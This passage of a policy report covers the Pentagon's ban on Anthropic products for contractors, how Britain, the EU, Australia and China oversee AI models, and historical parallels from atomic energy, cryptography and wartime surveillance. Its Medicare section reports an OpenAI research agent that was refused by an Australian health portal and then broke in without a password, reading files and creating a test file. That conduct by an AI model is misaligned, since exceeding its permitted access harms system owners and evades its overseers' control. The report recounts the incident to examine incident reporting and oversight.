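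The order reached companies slowly. On 9 July, 98 days into the Pentagon's 180-day period, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products in their systems by 1 August and to remove them by 1 September. Some had heard earlier, but a company that first learned of the order from this notice had 23 days to search its systems.

Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military office concerned had to apply, so a contractor that needed more time had to persuade that office to request an exemption.

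Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the certificates, though the firm sells advice on how to answer them. The simplest certificates asked a company to tick whether it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products to perform a contract. Even some of these were worded so poorly that a company could arguably have ticked either box.

Prime contractors often also asked whether any supplier used Claude, whether the company planned to adopt it, and how quickly the company could remove it. Some let a supplier answer only by certifying that a full audit of its systems and vendors had found no Anthropic products, or by attaching a plan to remove them all by a fixed date. Neither answer suits a company that uses Claude only for civilian customers. Many of the questionnaires also cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly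 lie to the federal government.

The Pentagon's broad question is understandable, since an official cannot easily tell which of a company's tools affect a military product. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a system-by-system review, according to the National Law Review. But this mostly shifted the work to contractors, who had to do their own review to answer the forms truthfully.

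### One subcontractor, three uses

Suppose a small subcontractor makes software that schedules aircraft repairs for the Air Force, and the software uses Claude to answer mechanics' questions. The company's engineers also write code with Claude, and the company sells hospitals a separate scheduling product built on Claude.

| Use of Claude | Hegseth's post | Formal designations, March | Present position |
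|---|---|---|---|
| In the Air Force product | Stop at once | Remove during the phase-out | Prohibited if the subcontract carries the exclusion; the 29 September deadline has passed |
| In internal coding tools | Stop at once | Stop for Air Force work; other work may continue | The same, but shared tools and code are a grey area |
| In the hospital product | Stop at once | May continue | May continue |

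The coding tools are the hardest case. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in the Air Force product is using it to perform the contract, even though the finished product contains no Claude. If Claude wrote code for the hospitals last year, it is less clear whether the company can now reuse it for the Air Force. It probably can, because the code is ordinary and no longer depends on Anthropic. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* was more cautious and warned in March that companies might have to disclose or undo the use of Claude in software builds for the Pentagon. An accounting system that uses Claude raises similar doubts if it invoices both hospitals and the Air Force.

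The hospital product poses a commercial problem even though it is legally simple. If the prime contractor demands certification that the whole company uses nothing from Anthropic, the subcontractor cannot truthfully sign. It can explain that its only remaining use is civilian, but the prime contractor might then choose a supplier that can sign. Uncertainty about which uses count as performing a contract may also lead some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely, according to the National Law Review. Contractors' caution could therefore bring about part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

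Dropping Claude entirely can also slow a contractor's work. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, says that one analyst used Claude Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days, and that similar reviews used to take a larger team several months (unwire.hk, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞*, 2026).

The same article reports that Amazon's government cloud now offers a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector security teams. Approved customers may use it with data covered by arms export rules. This could mislead a defence supplier, because permission to process such data there does not mean a Pentagon contract allows Claude.

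### Preparing for the next exclusion

A contractor can start with an inventory that lists each model by product, contract and supplier. This mainly takes staff time, and the list soon goes out of date because software vendors change models without telling every customer. Breaking Defense points out that a company may not even know that a program it bought relies on Anthropic. The FASCSA clauses also require a company to report a prohibited use within three business days of finding it, so the company needs a plan before it starts looking.

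A contractor can also put a layer of software between its product and the model, so that it can switch to another model. The layer is fairly cheap to build, but every prompt has to work with the replacement, and the company must test both models whenever either changes. It may also have to give up features that only one developer offers. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported a worry that military staff would keep checking for Claude's usual mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The staff who used Claude most would have the most to relearn.

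A contractor can use exit clauses to limit its financial losses if the government bans a model. It can ask the developer for the right to cancel without penalty, and ask the prime contractor for extra time and payment to replace the model. The developer may want a higher price or a shorter discount period in return. A small company that buys access on standard online terms probably won't get a cancellation clause.

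A contractor can easily send a written request for direction, asking which contract the ban covers, which clause supports it and whether internal tools count. A clear answer helps the contractor claim the cost of replacing the model and avoid removing more than it must. But the reply may come after the deadline, or impose a wider ban than the contractor hoped. A subcontractor has to go through the prime contractor, which adds delay. Meanwhile, it would be sensible to disable Claude in the Air Force product without deleting the connection, since the full D.C. Circuit could still reverse the September ruling.

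Switching developers does not remove the risk, because the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA does not require a bad motive. According to the National Law Review, that reading could cover any software company that can push an update or cut off a customer for nonpayment. CCIA, a technology trade association, also argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and keeps control of its safety stack, so a contractor that replaces Claude with ChatGPT still needs a backup.

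## How do governments outside the United States handle the same gap?

Most other governments depend on companies' cooperation, as Washington does, but they have less leverage because the leading developers are American. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. The European Union has a detailed AI law, but it exempts military and national security use. Australia had no arrangement requiring OpenAI to report a breach of a government health portal, and heard about it twelve weeks later. China has developers of its own and wide legal powers over them, though outsiders know little about how its military uses their models.

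| | Testing a model | Ordering a withdrawal | Learning of incidents | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | By agreement with the developer | No power written for AI models | Mostly by agreement | Ministry of Defence policy |
| European Union | The Commission can demand access to general-purpose models | The Commission can require it | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Left to member states |
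| Australia | By agreement | No power written for AI models | No AI-specific duty on developers yet | Defence policy |
| China | Required before many public launches | Regulators can suspend a service | Network operators must report serious cyber incidents within hours | Mostly unpublished |

### Britain tests by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry. The government founded it in November 2023 and has never asked Parliament to give it powers, so it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. Leading developers backed government testing at the Bletchley Park summit that month, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the institute access to their models before release. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had together tested new versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release.

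No law changed in between. The institute had hired industry specialists and could draw on Britain's intelligence agencies for cyber expertise, so developers probably cooperated because they learned something from the tests. It also helped that the institute could not block a release.

The government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They provide for sharing technical information and doing joint research with the institute, but they are not legally binding. Much of their content concerns public services and investment, and a minister who hopes a company will build data centres in Britain has a reason not to quarrel with it over a late or incomplete test. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but does not seem to have introduced a bill.

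Britain's Ministry of Defence writes its own AI policy. Since 2022 it has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can satisfy this requirement by setting the limits within which a weapon operates, without approving each shot, so the policy is closer to the Pentagon's directive than it sounds. JSP 936, an internal directive issued in November 2024, requires the different parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess risks throughout a system's life.

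A British analyst who wanted to rank targets with a commercial model would therefore need a documented risk assessment and an accountable officer, but JSP 936 does not set a maximum error rate for the resulting list. The ministry also does not seem to have published its terms with any frontier developer, so it is unclear whether it accepts their usage policies.

British law is clearer than American law about buying a million people's location records, at least when the buyer is an intelligence agency. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep and examine a large set of personal data, even one they bought, if most of the people in it are of no interest to them. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. An ordinary military command is outside that scheme and would have to rely on data protection law, which has an exemption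 for defence.

### Where the EU's AI Act stops

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models that no American agency has. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them against Fable 5 in June. If European officials had a similar worry about a model now, they could act under the AI Act instead of export law, but they would need evidence, and the developer could challenge them in court.

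Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them, so a contractor working for an army is exempt too. The legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Governments were also reluctant to let the Commission inspect their intelligence software.

Member states must therefore rely on their own constitutions, procurement rules and defence policies. The law of armed conflict and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind them, and people can challenge secret surveillance under the Convention. France can accept an all-lawful-uses clause and Germany can refuse one without either breaching the AI Act.

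The word "exclusively" causes trouble for a model with many uses. Consider an application that ranks vehicles in drone footage:

- An army uses it only to choose targets. The act does not apply.
- The army lends it to the police to find stolen cars. The act now applies to the police use, and the police must make sure the application complies.
- The supplier sells it to armies and police forces from the start. The supplier must comply with the act, but the army's own use remains exempt.

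The AI Act can therefore cover the same software in one case and exempt it in another, depending on who uses it and why. A government could call a police operation a national security matter to avoid the rules. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar move in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), holding that governments could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security when they made phone companies keep customers' data. But the AI Act's exemption extends to private companies doing security work, so the court might have less room to object.

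The exemption also refers to AI *systems*, such as the drone application, not to the general-purpose models inside them, which have their own chapter. If OpenAI sells a model commercially in Europe, its duties for that model continue even when a defence ministry is among the customers, including reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

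### The Medicare breach

Australia had nothing similar when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government systems. OpenAI had given the agent a research task on medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, the breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

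The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But he said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it.

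According to the documents, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the incident, which its security team had recorded by 12 August. About four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, kept for tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email a day and a half later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

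OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government caused the last two weeks of it. Services Australia's security chief also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach unless both sides consented. He may have had a good reason, since announcing a flaw before fixing it invites others to exploit it, but the affected government was also trying to control when people found out.

Australia's existing reporting laws were little help because they mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system, and Services Australia could not report an intrusion it had not noticed. The criminal law also fits poorly, since the main offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says the breach was accidental, and officials were still considering in October whether the company had broken the law.

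### The hearing and what followed

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a joint parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

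Kwon also disclosed that OpenAI had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, which suggests that earlier counts of a few dozen incidents across the industry were too low. He said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

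Altman declined to appear before the committee and sent Kwon instead. Khaleej Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) that a separate Senate inquiry had also written to Altman and Amodei asking them to testify. An Australian committee can summon people in Australia but has no practical way to compel a chief executive in San Francisco to appear.

The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency, and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. It is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The taskforce does not seem to have published its findings.

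A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If Australia had adopted the EU code's five-day deadline, counted from 12 August, it would have heard by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. But the deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, and the company could have argued that reading a few program files was not serious. A useful law would also have to name an office that answers at night and at weekends.

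### What allies lost in June

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed allied governments a different risk, that US export controls could restrict their access to AI models. As Harvard Law Review explains, the export order had no exemption for friendly countries and treated any organisation not incorporated in the United States as foreign. A British hospital therefore needed the same licence as a Chinese laboratory.

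Everyone outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July. Many users could switch to older Claude models or other companies' models. The loss was greater for anyone using the new models to find software flaws, because an attacker could look for the same flaws in the meantime. No allied government seems to have published an account of what it lost.

Allies also had to wait longer for access to Mythos 5. Under Lutnick's letter of 26 June, a French engineer at an approved American bank could get access before France's cyber defenders, who would have needed a licence until 30 June.

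After that date, a foreign government or company still had to be selected, which effectively meant persuading both Anthropic and the US government. Neither seems to have published criteria for foreign applicants. Britain's institute has an advantage because developers already let it test their models, but that permission does not allow British hospitals to use the models to fix their software.

An ally that wants to be less exposed has four broad options:

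| Choice | Who can cut it off | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| American model over the internet | The developer, or Washington through the developer | Access can end within hours |
| American model on the ally's own servers | A copy may keep running, but updates can stop | Developers seldom hand over their best models |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, once it is downloaded | Many strong ones are Chinese, and the user must maintain it |
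| Domestic model | The ally's own government or developer | Expensive, and probably weaker |

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral, whose models it can run on French infrastructure. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 to support domestic companies. Both decisions came before the June suspension, so they are poor evidence of how allies reacted to it. It is unclear how much any government has moved to domestic or open-weight models since.

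Open-weight models make an ally less dependent on Washington, but partly by making it rely on Chinese developers. In 2025, the American government tested DeepSeek's models and found that agents built on them were much easier to hijack than agents built on American models. An ally can examine and retrain an open-weight model, unlike Claude, but hidden weaknesses are hard to find.

Allies may also find it harder to host American models at home. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carries this out, allies would have to send more of their requests to servers in the United States.

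### What is known about China

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its model with the authorities before launching a public AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, or have it blocked if it is foreign.

China also has a published pass mark, which the Pentagon lacks. A 2024 standard calls for developers to test a model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These figures mostly concern forbidden content, including political content, so a model could meet all of them and still put the wrong building on a target list.

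China's government has much broader powers over companies than the US government does. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. A 2021 rule requires makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. If a Chinese developer's model found flaws in the developer's own products, officials could therefore learn of them before customers did.

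How these powers work in practice is less clear. The 2023 rules cover only models offered to the public, so they would not apply to a purely military one. The People's Liberation Army does not publish its contracts with developers. A Chinese developer could in theory object to a military use, but no public dispute like Anthropic's seems to have occurred. Developers may agree with such uses, be afraid to refuse, or negotiate in private.

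Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama. Llama's usage policy banned military use, but because the model is open-weight, Meta had no way to withdraw the copy.

### A hotline with no agreed definition of an incident

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 24 September, when a reporter asked, a Chinese spokesman would not confirm that the two countries had agreed to set up an emergency hotline on AI safety (Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026)). The next day the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

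The Chinese foreign ministry then described the agreement in similar terms. But neither government has publicly defined an incident or named who answers at each end. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out both gaps before the leaders met again in November. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an agent accessing another country's websites without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The definition matters because a breach like the Australian Medicare one would count as an incident under Triolo's test but not Chan's.

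Triolo also points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The lack of such rules is probably the bigger obstacle on the American side. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for four weeks before it told Australia, and no federal law required it to tell Washington. If the portal had been Chinese and Beijing had called to ask whether it was under attack, American officials might have had no information to give.

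Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day without giving details.

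Bessent described a more specific result, that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also gave a narrower version, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A general's approval of a campaign would satisfy the narrower version, even if software then chose every target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so nobody can check which version the leaders meant.

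The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng co-chaired the first round of the dialogue in September, and that the next round would be on 27 November. There seems to be no public confirmation that the second round took place or that the channel is working.

### Law or bargaining power?

Some of these differences come from law. Parliament requires British intelligence agencies to get a warrant for bulk data, the AI Act allows the European Commission to recall a model, and Chinese law requires tests before launch. Australia could adopt a reporting duty next year with the wealth and power it already has.

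Bargaining power explains more about governments' access to models. Britain's institute gets early access because developers find its work useful and want good relations with the government. Allies had no legal claim to Mythos. Kwon flew to Sydney because OpenAI cared about its reputation and its Australian business. Altman did not come, and Australia could not compel him to.

A law's usefulness also depends on the government's ability to enforce it. The EU can threaten a large fine because American developers want European customers, but withdrawing a model would also deprive European users of it. The US government has less explicit authority to withdraw a model, yet its June letter worked within hours because Anthropic's staff and offices are within reach of American prosecutors. China can enforce its rules against its own developers for the same reason.

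Laws on the military use of AI differ less between countries than the politics do. Britain, the EU's member states and the United States all leave most of the detail to defence ministries and their contracts. An ally buying an American model can ask for the terms the Pentagon got, but it has a smaller budget and fewer alternatives, and the developer may need the US government's permission to supply the model at all.

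## How were earlier security technologies handled before their laws were written?

Officials stretched their existing powers, and Congress usually wrote rules only after the public learned what they were doing. This happened with atomic energy after 1945, cryptography (the science of codes) in the late 1970s and telephone surveillance after 2001. Congress wrote no law for Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing drone footage. The main limit on Google's role in such work was the company's own promise, which it dropped in 2025.

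| | Atomic energy, 1945–46 | Cryptography, 1977–87 | Phone surveillance, 2001–08 | Project Maven, 2017–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Army, until Congress acted | The NSA, later with researchers' agreement | The President and a few officials | The Pentagon and Google's management |
| By what authority | Wartime powers | Patent-secrecy and arms-export laws, then consent | The President's claimed constitutional powers | A contract |
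| What stayed secret | Most technical data | Often the reasons for an objection | The programme and its legal basis | The contract's details |
| What ended the gap | A statute in 1946 | A statute in 1987, but only in part | A leak, court orders and a statute in 2008 | Nothing so far |
| What survived | Strict secrecy | Voluntary review, at least into the 1990s | Surveillance without individual warrants | Maven, but not Google's pledge |

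### Atomic energy: a civilian commission with military secrecy

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Army still ran the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. The Army controlled the factories, the uranium and the secrets, so General Leslie Groves, who led the project, could continue the work under wartime powers.

The War Department also drafted the first permanent law, the May–Johnson bill. The Nuclear Museum notes that it would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over further development. On 3 October, Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves told the House that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, but many of the project's other scientists did not. The American Physical Society reports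 that they campaigned against it and that Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December that put a civilian commission in charge and encouraged scientists to share information. Groves objected that the bill had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. A spy case in February 1946 helped his side, and Congress tightened the secrecy provisions. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, and the commission took over on 1 January 1947, according to Nuremberg Media's *Control Over Nuclear Power Transferred to Civilian Authorities in US* (2021).

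The scientists therefore won the argument over who should be in charge but lost much of the argument over secrecy. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of atomic weapons and the production of their material. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used this rule to get an injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources. The injunction became pointless when a newspaper published similar information.

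Secrecy also kept most members of Congress from knowing, when they wrote the law, that Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to cooperate on the bomb. The act barred such cooperation and cut Britain off. Congress might have done this after the spy case even if members had known of the agreement.

### Cryptography: warnings, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that some of the papers for its next cryptography conference might break the arms-export rules. He gave only his home address, but a journalist soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the NSA had tried to suppress academic work. According to the NSA's own history, since declassified, Meyer did act on his own, but he had been promoting the idea inside the agency.

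The conference went ahead, but a private letter with no legal force had changed what researchers were willing to do. Pierce (1984) reports in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not cover the cost of a prosecution. The student's supervisor presented the paper instead.

The government also used a law that did have force, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order six months later. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The Patent Office gave no reason, end date or indication of how to appeal, according to Wallerstein (1982) in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar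 order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

Inman first wanted a new law. The NSA's draft would have let a board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years and punished violations with up to five years in prison. Congress showed no interest. In May 1978 the Justice Department also concluded, in a nonbinding memo, that using the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing was unconstitutional. With both ways of compelling researchers in doubt, Inman began talking to universities.

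The result was the Public Cryptography Study Group, nine people who included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's top lawyer. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary system:

1. A researcher sends a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any changes it wants, as far as secrecy allows.
3. A researcher who disagrees can ask a committee of five to review the objection. The NSA's director appoints two members, and the President's science adviser appoints three.
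4. The researcher may still ignore the advice and publish.

According to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and found security problems in two. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the total at about 200 by 1984. The NSA challenged nine of them, and the authors changed six and withdrew three.

### Did voluntary review fail?

Researchers seem to have used the NSA's system for reviewing cryptography papers. It had received 200 submissions by 1984, and Wallerstein estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so those submissions would be a large share of its output unless the field was growing very fast. Pierce, however, thought researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system, as a 1982 book he quoted claimed. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that the system was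 still operating, that the NSA had requested few changes, and that there seemed to be no lasting harm to research.

By the early 1990s, strong encryption software was spreading online and the main dispute had moved from research papers to product exports, so the review system became less important. It is unclear when the review ended, or whether it ever formally did.

Wallerstein attributes its early success to cryptography being an unusual field, with only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other. The NSA understood the work as well as they did, and few papers caused trouble. But in the 1970s the NSA had reviewed a grant application from Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods. The application was so general that the agency failed to spot the threat and returned it without comment.

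Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. That did not happen in cryptography, but Pierce reports that the NSA threatened to enforce stricter laws if researchers did not cooperate. The Defense Department showed that such threats could work in another field when it forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in 1982.

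Congress settled part of the dispute with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made a civilian agency, now NIST, responsible for security standards for unclassified government systems. The government substantially relaxed its export rules for encryption only later, in 1996 and 2000.

### Phone companies that relied on a letter

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain communications into and out of the United States without the court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, Bush relied on his constitutional powers and on Congress's vote to use force after the September 11 attacks. He renewed the authorisation until the end of 2006, usually for several weeks at a time.

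The NSA needed the phone companies' help because the companies owned the cables. emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), a blog post, quotes a draft inspector general's report on the first letters to the companies. The letters stated that the President had authorised the request and that the Attorney General agreed it was legal. The PSP IG Group (2009), the inspectors general who reviewed the programme, reported that former Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later told investigators it was important for the companies' staff to know this.

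Few people could check the legal reasoning. In December 2003, the NSA's inspector general asked the Vice President's counsel for the legal opinions and was told that the request should come from the agency's director. The NSA had briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees within weeks of the first order, but secrecy made it hard for those leaders to consult anyone else.

Requests outside the programme were sometimes even less careful. *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), by the Justice Department's inspector general, describes an FBI unit chief who approved informal letters requesting phone records but did not consult the FBI's own national security lawyers. He relied partly on a phone company analyst's assurance that "the lawyers" had approved the letters.

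At least one company, Qwest, refused to hand over customers' call records without a court order, according to press reports in 2006. Its former chief executive later claimed, while fighting insider-trading charges, that the government had withheld contracts from the company as punishment. He never proved it.

The *New York Times* revealed the surveillance in December 2005, and customers sued AT&T and other companies. In July 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco, Vaughn Walker, refused to dismiss the main case. He thought no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed the alleged mass surveillance was legal. Meanwhile the government gradually brought the programme under the secret surveillance court's orders, finishing in January 2007.

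Congress ended most of the lawsuits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Under the act, a court had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a written request from a senior official. The request had to state that the President had authorised the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the companies' immunity in 2011.

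The same act gave the NSA lasting permission to target foreigners abroad through American companies. The surveillance court approves the general procedures each year but does not issue a warrant for each target. Congress therefore replaced the President's claimed authority with a law and some court supervision, but kept much of the surveillance.

### Google's pledge

Google helped Maven's software recognise objects in drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms, though it remained willing to do other military work.

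The employees had influence because Google feared losing engineers who could easily find other jobs. But the work continued, with Palantir replacing Google. The protest probably encouraged the Pentagon to adopt its own AI principles in 2020, but these are internal policy.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security. Google joined the Pentagon's frontier AI programme five months later.

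A company can reasonably change its mind as technology and world politics change, and Google never promised to keep the principles forever. But employees who had stayed because of the pledge could not enforce it, and neither could the people the software might help target.

### Where the analogies break down

Frontier AI differs in ownership from the atomic bomb, to which people often compare it. In 1946 Congress could hand the Army's factories to a civilian commission without taking much from anyone. Private companies with investors and millions of customers own frontier models, so a similar commission would have to buy the models, seize them or license their owners.

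Military and commercial use also came in a different order for nuclear technology than for AI. The bomb came before nuclear power stations, and the strict secrecy of 1946 disrupted few businesses. Congress relaxed it in 1954 so that licensed companies could use some of the data. AI companies, by contrast, were selling models to banks and hospitals before the Pentagon adopted them widely. A rule that made all technical knowledge about frontier models secret from the moment it was created would disrupt work that has nothing to do with weapons. A narrower rule, limited to information such as instructions for making a pathogen, would be closer to how the Restricted Data category works.

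Cryptography is a better comparison for a technology with both civilian and military uses. Banks needed strong encryption, and Wallerstein recognised that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving businesses exposed. Software companies made a similar complaint when the June export order took away models they used to find flaws.

Advance review is less important for AI than it was for cryptography papers, because a developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, while a published paper can't be recalled. Open-weight models are an exception, since they can't be recalled after release either.

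Monthly updates also make frontier models harder to oversee, because each significant update needs a new review. The NSA could review a cryptography paper once, and the phone network of 2001 changed slowly enough that a lawyer could describe in one opinion what the companies were doing. An update to a frontier model can change the activity even if the contract and the legal opinion stay the same.

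The surveillance case also resembles the present in that private companies owned what the government needed. But the phone companies mainly gave the NSA access to data, which its analysts then examined. A frontier model can do some of the analysis itself, so its developer has more influence over the result and arguably more responsibility for it.

Maven is the closest match, since it involved a private AI company, a military customer and a dispute over use. But Google supplied fairly narrow image-recognition tools, while the Pentagon used Claude for many tasks and took months to move its classified work to other models.

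The selection of cases is also limited, because all four are American and all became public. An interim arrangement that worked quietly or failed unnoticed would be missing. Supporters of licensing can cite the Atomic Energy Act, while opponents can cite the encryption export rules that the government later relaxed. The cases are a poor basis for predicting what Congress will do about AI, but good evidence of how temporary arrangements can go wrong.

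### Lessons that still apply

Voluntary rules work better if people know what they cover. Pierce writes that the American government asked newspapers to censor themselves in both world wars. The First World War system was largely ineffective, partly because publications outside it printed the same information. In the Second World War, officials issued a narrow code that named the types of military information an enemy could use, and compliance was generally good. Patriotism after Pearl Harbor must have helped, but editors could also tell what to leave out. AI companies, by contrast, were unsure this September which models the White House framework covered.

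A voluntary system can also have an appeal and a deadline. The Public Cryptography Study Group set up an appeal committee without any new law. In 1980 the National Science Foundation gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant on the condition that he submit potentially sensitive results before publishing. He had to delay publication only if the government finished its review within 60 days. The current framework has a 30-day limit but no known appeal. Officials could add an appeal committee without giving up secrecy by choosing members with security clearances.

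Appeals would be more valuable to AI developers than they were to cryptographers, because a developer loses sales every day it holds back a finished model. Cryptographers lost little time, since they could send a paper to the NSA and a journal simultaneously.

Temporary arrangements can also shape permanent law. The secrecy of the Manhattan Project continued under the civilian commission, and much of Bush's surveillance continued under the 2008 act. One reason is that officials already depend on the existing system by the time Congress acts, and can warn that changing it would be dangerous. They may be right, but their dependence makes the first informal choices more important than they look. Outsiders can still change the plan if they organise before the law passes, as the scientists did in 1945.

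### Was retroactive immunity fair?

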